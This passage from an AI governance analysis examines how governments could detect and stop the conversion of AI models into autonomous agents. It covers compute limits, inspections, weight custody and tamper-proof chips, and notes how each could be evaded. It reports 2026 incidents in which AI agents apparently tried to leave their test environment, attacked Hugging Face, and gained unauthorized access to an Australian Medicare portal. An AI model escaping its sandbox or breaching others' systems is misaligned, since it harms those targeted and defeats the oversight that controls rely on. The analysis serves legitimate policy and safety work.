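The search would miss some conversions, because a customer could split the queries among several accounts or providers. It would also raise some false alarms, because plenty of permitted software sends queries automatically. If the developer is converting the model, it also controls the logs.

A licensed firm might instead run the weights on its own chips, where the developer can't see the queries. Inspectors could visit, compare the firm's declared work with its power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of that work elsewhere. These checks reveal training best. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they answer queries, so slow connections between groups of chips can hinder training while still allowing the chips to answer queries. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* suggests such limits but questions whether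 they would still work if engineers got better at training across scattered chips. The limits wouldn't reveal scaffolding, because the chips only answer queries and the scaffolding's loop can run on an ordinary computer.

Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run them privately, leaving an overseer with no logs to search and no licensed premises to inspect. An informant or published scaffolding might reveal a conversion, but otherwise the first sign may be something the agent does. Under the draft treaty, governments would try only to prevent large modifications to released weights, on the premise that they can't stop people from using them.

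A large new training run is much easier to notice. One H100 chip uses about 700 watts, as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can spot the electrical substations and waste heat, and chip sellers have records of their customers. The draft treaty estimates that intelligence services could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s, might find those with 1,000, and would have quite a difficult time finding clusters of fewer than 100.

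Small clusters are also slow, which partly makes up for this. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval for those above 10²². The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each threshold. It also gives the draft's expected time, from the start of the agreement, for governments to register all clusters of each size.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Clusters registered by |
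|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the largest clusters, governments would find each cluster just before it could finish a banned run started on the first day of the agreement. The registration dates are guesses and leave little margin. If finding every 100-chip cluster took 120 days instead of 100, a hidden one could finish its run first. The largest clusters could finish in hours, but governments generally know where they are and could have inspectors ready before the agreement began.

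### Stopping a conversion

A developer that serves its own model can cut off a customer within minutes of deciding to. Even a late cutoff disables the tool, because the scaffolding is useless without the model. But the customer might have saved enough of the model's answers to train a separate agent, or might switch to another provider.

A regulator can revoke a firm's license and order it to delete the weights, but can't be sure that nobody kept a copy. Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. Governments can stop a training run by cutting the power or seizing the chips, if they act before the run is finished and somebody copies the result.

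The numbers in this table are illustrative. As in the earlier example, scaffolding takes two weeks and training a new agent takes 40.

| Case | Conversion time | Noticed | Stopped | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model served by its developer | 14 days | Day 3 | Day 4 | 10 days |
| Weights held by a licensed firm | 14 days | Day 30, at a monthly inspection | Day 35 | None (21 days late) |
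| Openly released weights | 14 days | Perhaps when the agent does harm | Never, because copies remain | None |
| New training run | 280 days | Day 100 | Day 130 | 150 days |

Conversion time can therefore measure the response window for a served model or a new training run, much as breakout time did for Iran's declared plants. It can't do this for released weights, because no effective response is possible after release, but it could still help governments decide whether to allow the release. For example, a government might bar developers from publishing any tool that a small company could convert within a year.

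International procedures would use up some of the time available to respond. Under the draft treaty, a country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's governing council then orders an inspection, the country must open the site within 24 hours. The process would take about six days plus the council's deliberations, which is fast compared with the 24 days for suspect sites under the Iran deal. But the council would at first include only the United States and China, and it orders inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites.

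Each would still have its own intelligence agencies, and the draft allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. A strike might stop a large training run, but it would make little sense against scaffolding, which somebody could restart from a copy on another computer.

### How long discovery took in 2026

The table gives three days for noticing misuse of a served model, which may be optimistic. Two incidents in 2026 show how long it can take to discover what an AI agent has done, although both involved existing agents rather than converted tools.

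OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, nine days after the attack began. The agents had first tried to leave their test environment around July 9, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai based partly on anonymous sources. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

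The second delay was longer. On June 18 an agent gained unauthorized access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This came to light in August, at least six weeks later, and the Australian government received a report on September 10, 12 weeks after the access. If conversion took two weeks, a nine-day delay would leave five days to respond, and a six-week delay would leave none.

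In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says it had turned off certain safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities, and argues that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behavior. That may be true of models OpenAI serves to customers, but someone converting a tool using a private copy of the weights would also leave the guardrails off.

A conversion could also go unnoticed for longer than either incident. Both agents reached other people's systems, and those people had a chance to notice, whereas a conversion need not affect any outsider until the agent is finished. An overseer looking specifically for conversions might notice them sooner, though. Two cases can't establish a typical delay, particularly since undiscovered incidents aren't counted.

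### Keeping the weights in custody

If governments can't respond faster, they can try to slow conversion, for example by keeping the weights on the developer's servers. In the earlier illustration, this lengthened the harder conversion from 12 weeks to 30 but did not lengthen the easier one.

Custody has serious drawbacks. Customers have to send their private data to the developer, independent researchers can't examine the model properly, and a few companies decide who may use it. A thief needs to steal only one copy of the weights to defeat it, and it doesn't protect against misuse of models whose weights are already public.

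Special hardware might let a licensed firm run a model without being able to copy it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a second chip that can check everything going in and out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that such devices could keep the model's weights from moving to any unapproved chip. The firm's queries could stay private, and a licensing authority could disable the firm's chips by refusing to renew their operating licenses.

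An attacker might need to break into only one device to extract the model's weights, however. Aarne and Petrie recommend thorough tests on a random sample of new devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If an attacker had tampered with 1,000 devices during manufacture, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance would be only 0.1% if the attacker had tampered with a single device. Sampling therefore protects much better against a large illegal training run, which needs many chips, than against the loss of one copy of the weights. Cameras and later inspections would have to provide most of the protection against such a loss.

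### Monitored rules and rules built into chips

Governments could use the same hardware in two ways. Under a monitored agreement, the chips would provide proof of how their owners had used them, and other countries would punish violations by political means. Alternatively, the chips could block forbidden work, such as training runs above a certain size. Changing the built-in rules would require digital signatures from all or most of the members, so no government could suddenly abandon them.

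Aarne and Petrie think a monitored agreement would probably be more stable than rules built into chips. If one country secretly found a way around the built-in rules, the others would still be bound by them and might need time to unlock their chips. The cheater could also veto any change to the rules. Under a monitored agreement, the others could resume their programs as soon as they discovered the violation, so the violator would gain less from cheating.

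In their simple model, two rival blocs value winning a race 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and a bloc that cheats first has at most a 75% chance of winning. Both blocs would keep to the agreement if they believed the race carried even a 10% risk of catastrophe. Like Gan's model of a pause, this one depends on values that nobody has measured.

Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a breach that could be decisive within hours, because retaliation would come too late. They don't consider this very plausible now. Their argument also applies less well to converted tools, because the violator could be a criminal group that doesn't care about retaliation. Built-in rules would still restrict any smuggled chips the group used.

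Neither approach solves the problem of scaffolding. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip can't detect malicious use, because the same search for software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. Similarly, a chip does the same calculations whether a person reads the answer or scaffolding acts on it. Chips could block any model that shows too much agency in a test, but the test would have to be fully automatic and very hard to cheat.

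The hardware is also years away. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes adding the guarantee processor to future chips, and the draft treaty gives an estimate of two to five years for developing sufficiently secure mechanisms. Governments could also abuse their control over what chips may run. Aarne and Petrie would limit this danger by always letting small clusters run anything, but that would allow a small fine-tuning run too.

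### Limiting compute

The draft treaty's compute limits are among the most detailed proposed. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and cap further training of existing models at 10²³. For runs that need approval, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would see all the code and data before training began. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

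These limits would barely slow most conversions. They don't cover scaffolding, because the draft's definition of training excludes methods that don't change the weights, such as prompting. Fine-tuning Kimi-Dev, which has 72 billion weights, would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ calculations per pass (own estimate). That is less than a fiftieth of the level that requires approval, and 16 H100s could do it within a day. Singhal and colleagues used far more data, 33 billion tokens, but training on that much would require approval only if the model used more than about 50 billion weights for each token.

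The draft aims to prevent superintelligence and lets people keep using existing AI, so this isn't really a failure of the draft. Its limits would still block anyone who had to train a powerful agent from scratch, and they would slow long reinforcement learning runs. Sixteen H100s would need about 73 days to reach the 10²³ cap.

The limits also weaken as algorithms improve. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take a ninth as many in two years, and 16 H100s could finish it in 81 days instead of two years. The draft therefore bans research that would make training much more efficient. This ban is probably its most controversial provision, and *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* calls the difficulty of verifying it a weak point.

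Compute limits would also prevent a lot of useful work. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times as much training compute as the draft would allow. Destroying chips and the factories that make them would provide more protection, since a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. But people would lose the AI services they already use, and the draft concludes that the added protection isn't clearly worth that loss.

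### Withholding agent training or general ability

Developers could leave recordings of agents out of a tool's training. Inspectors could check this, because under the draft treaty they would already see the data for any new run large enough to need approval. They could also refuse to approve reinforcement learning on agent tasks.

This would probably delay a well-prepared actor only a little, because fine-tuning can supply the missing training, as it did for Singhal and colleagues' model, and thousands of agent recordings are already public. It would also burden everyone who uses agents lawfully, and companies would have to give up one of their main products.

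Narrow design offers stronger protection, because a model like the protein-structure predictor gives an actor little to convert. The draft treaty would let its technical body exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even for training runs above the usual ban threshold. But people would need a separate system for each job and would lose general assistants, which are useful because they can handle unfamiliar requests.

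Developers and regulators would also disagree about what counts as narrow. A model that only writes software covers one subject, but writing software is much of what a computer agent does. A conversion trial could help settle such a dispute. If the control teams, working without the model, built a general agent as quickly as the teams that had it, the model would count as narrow for this purpose.
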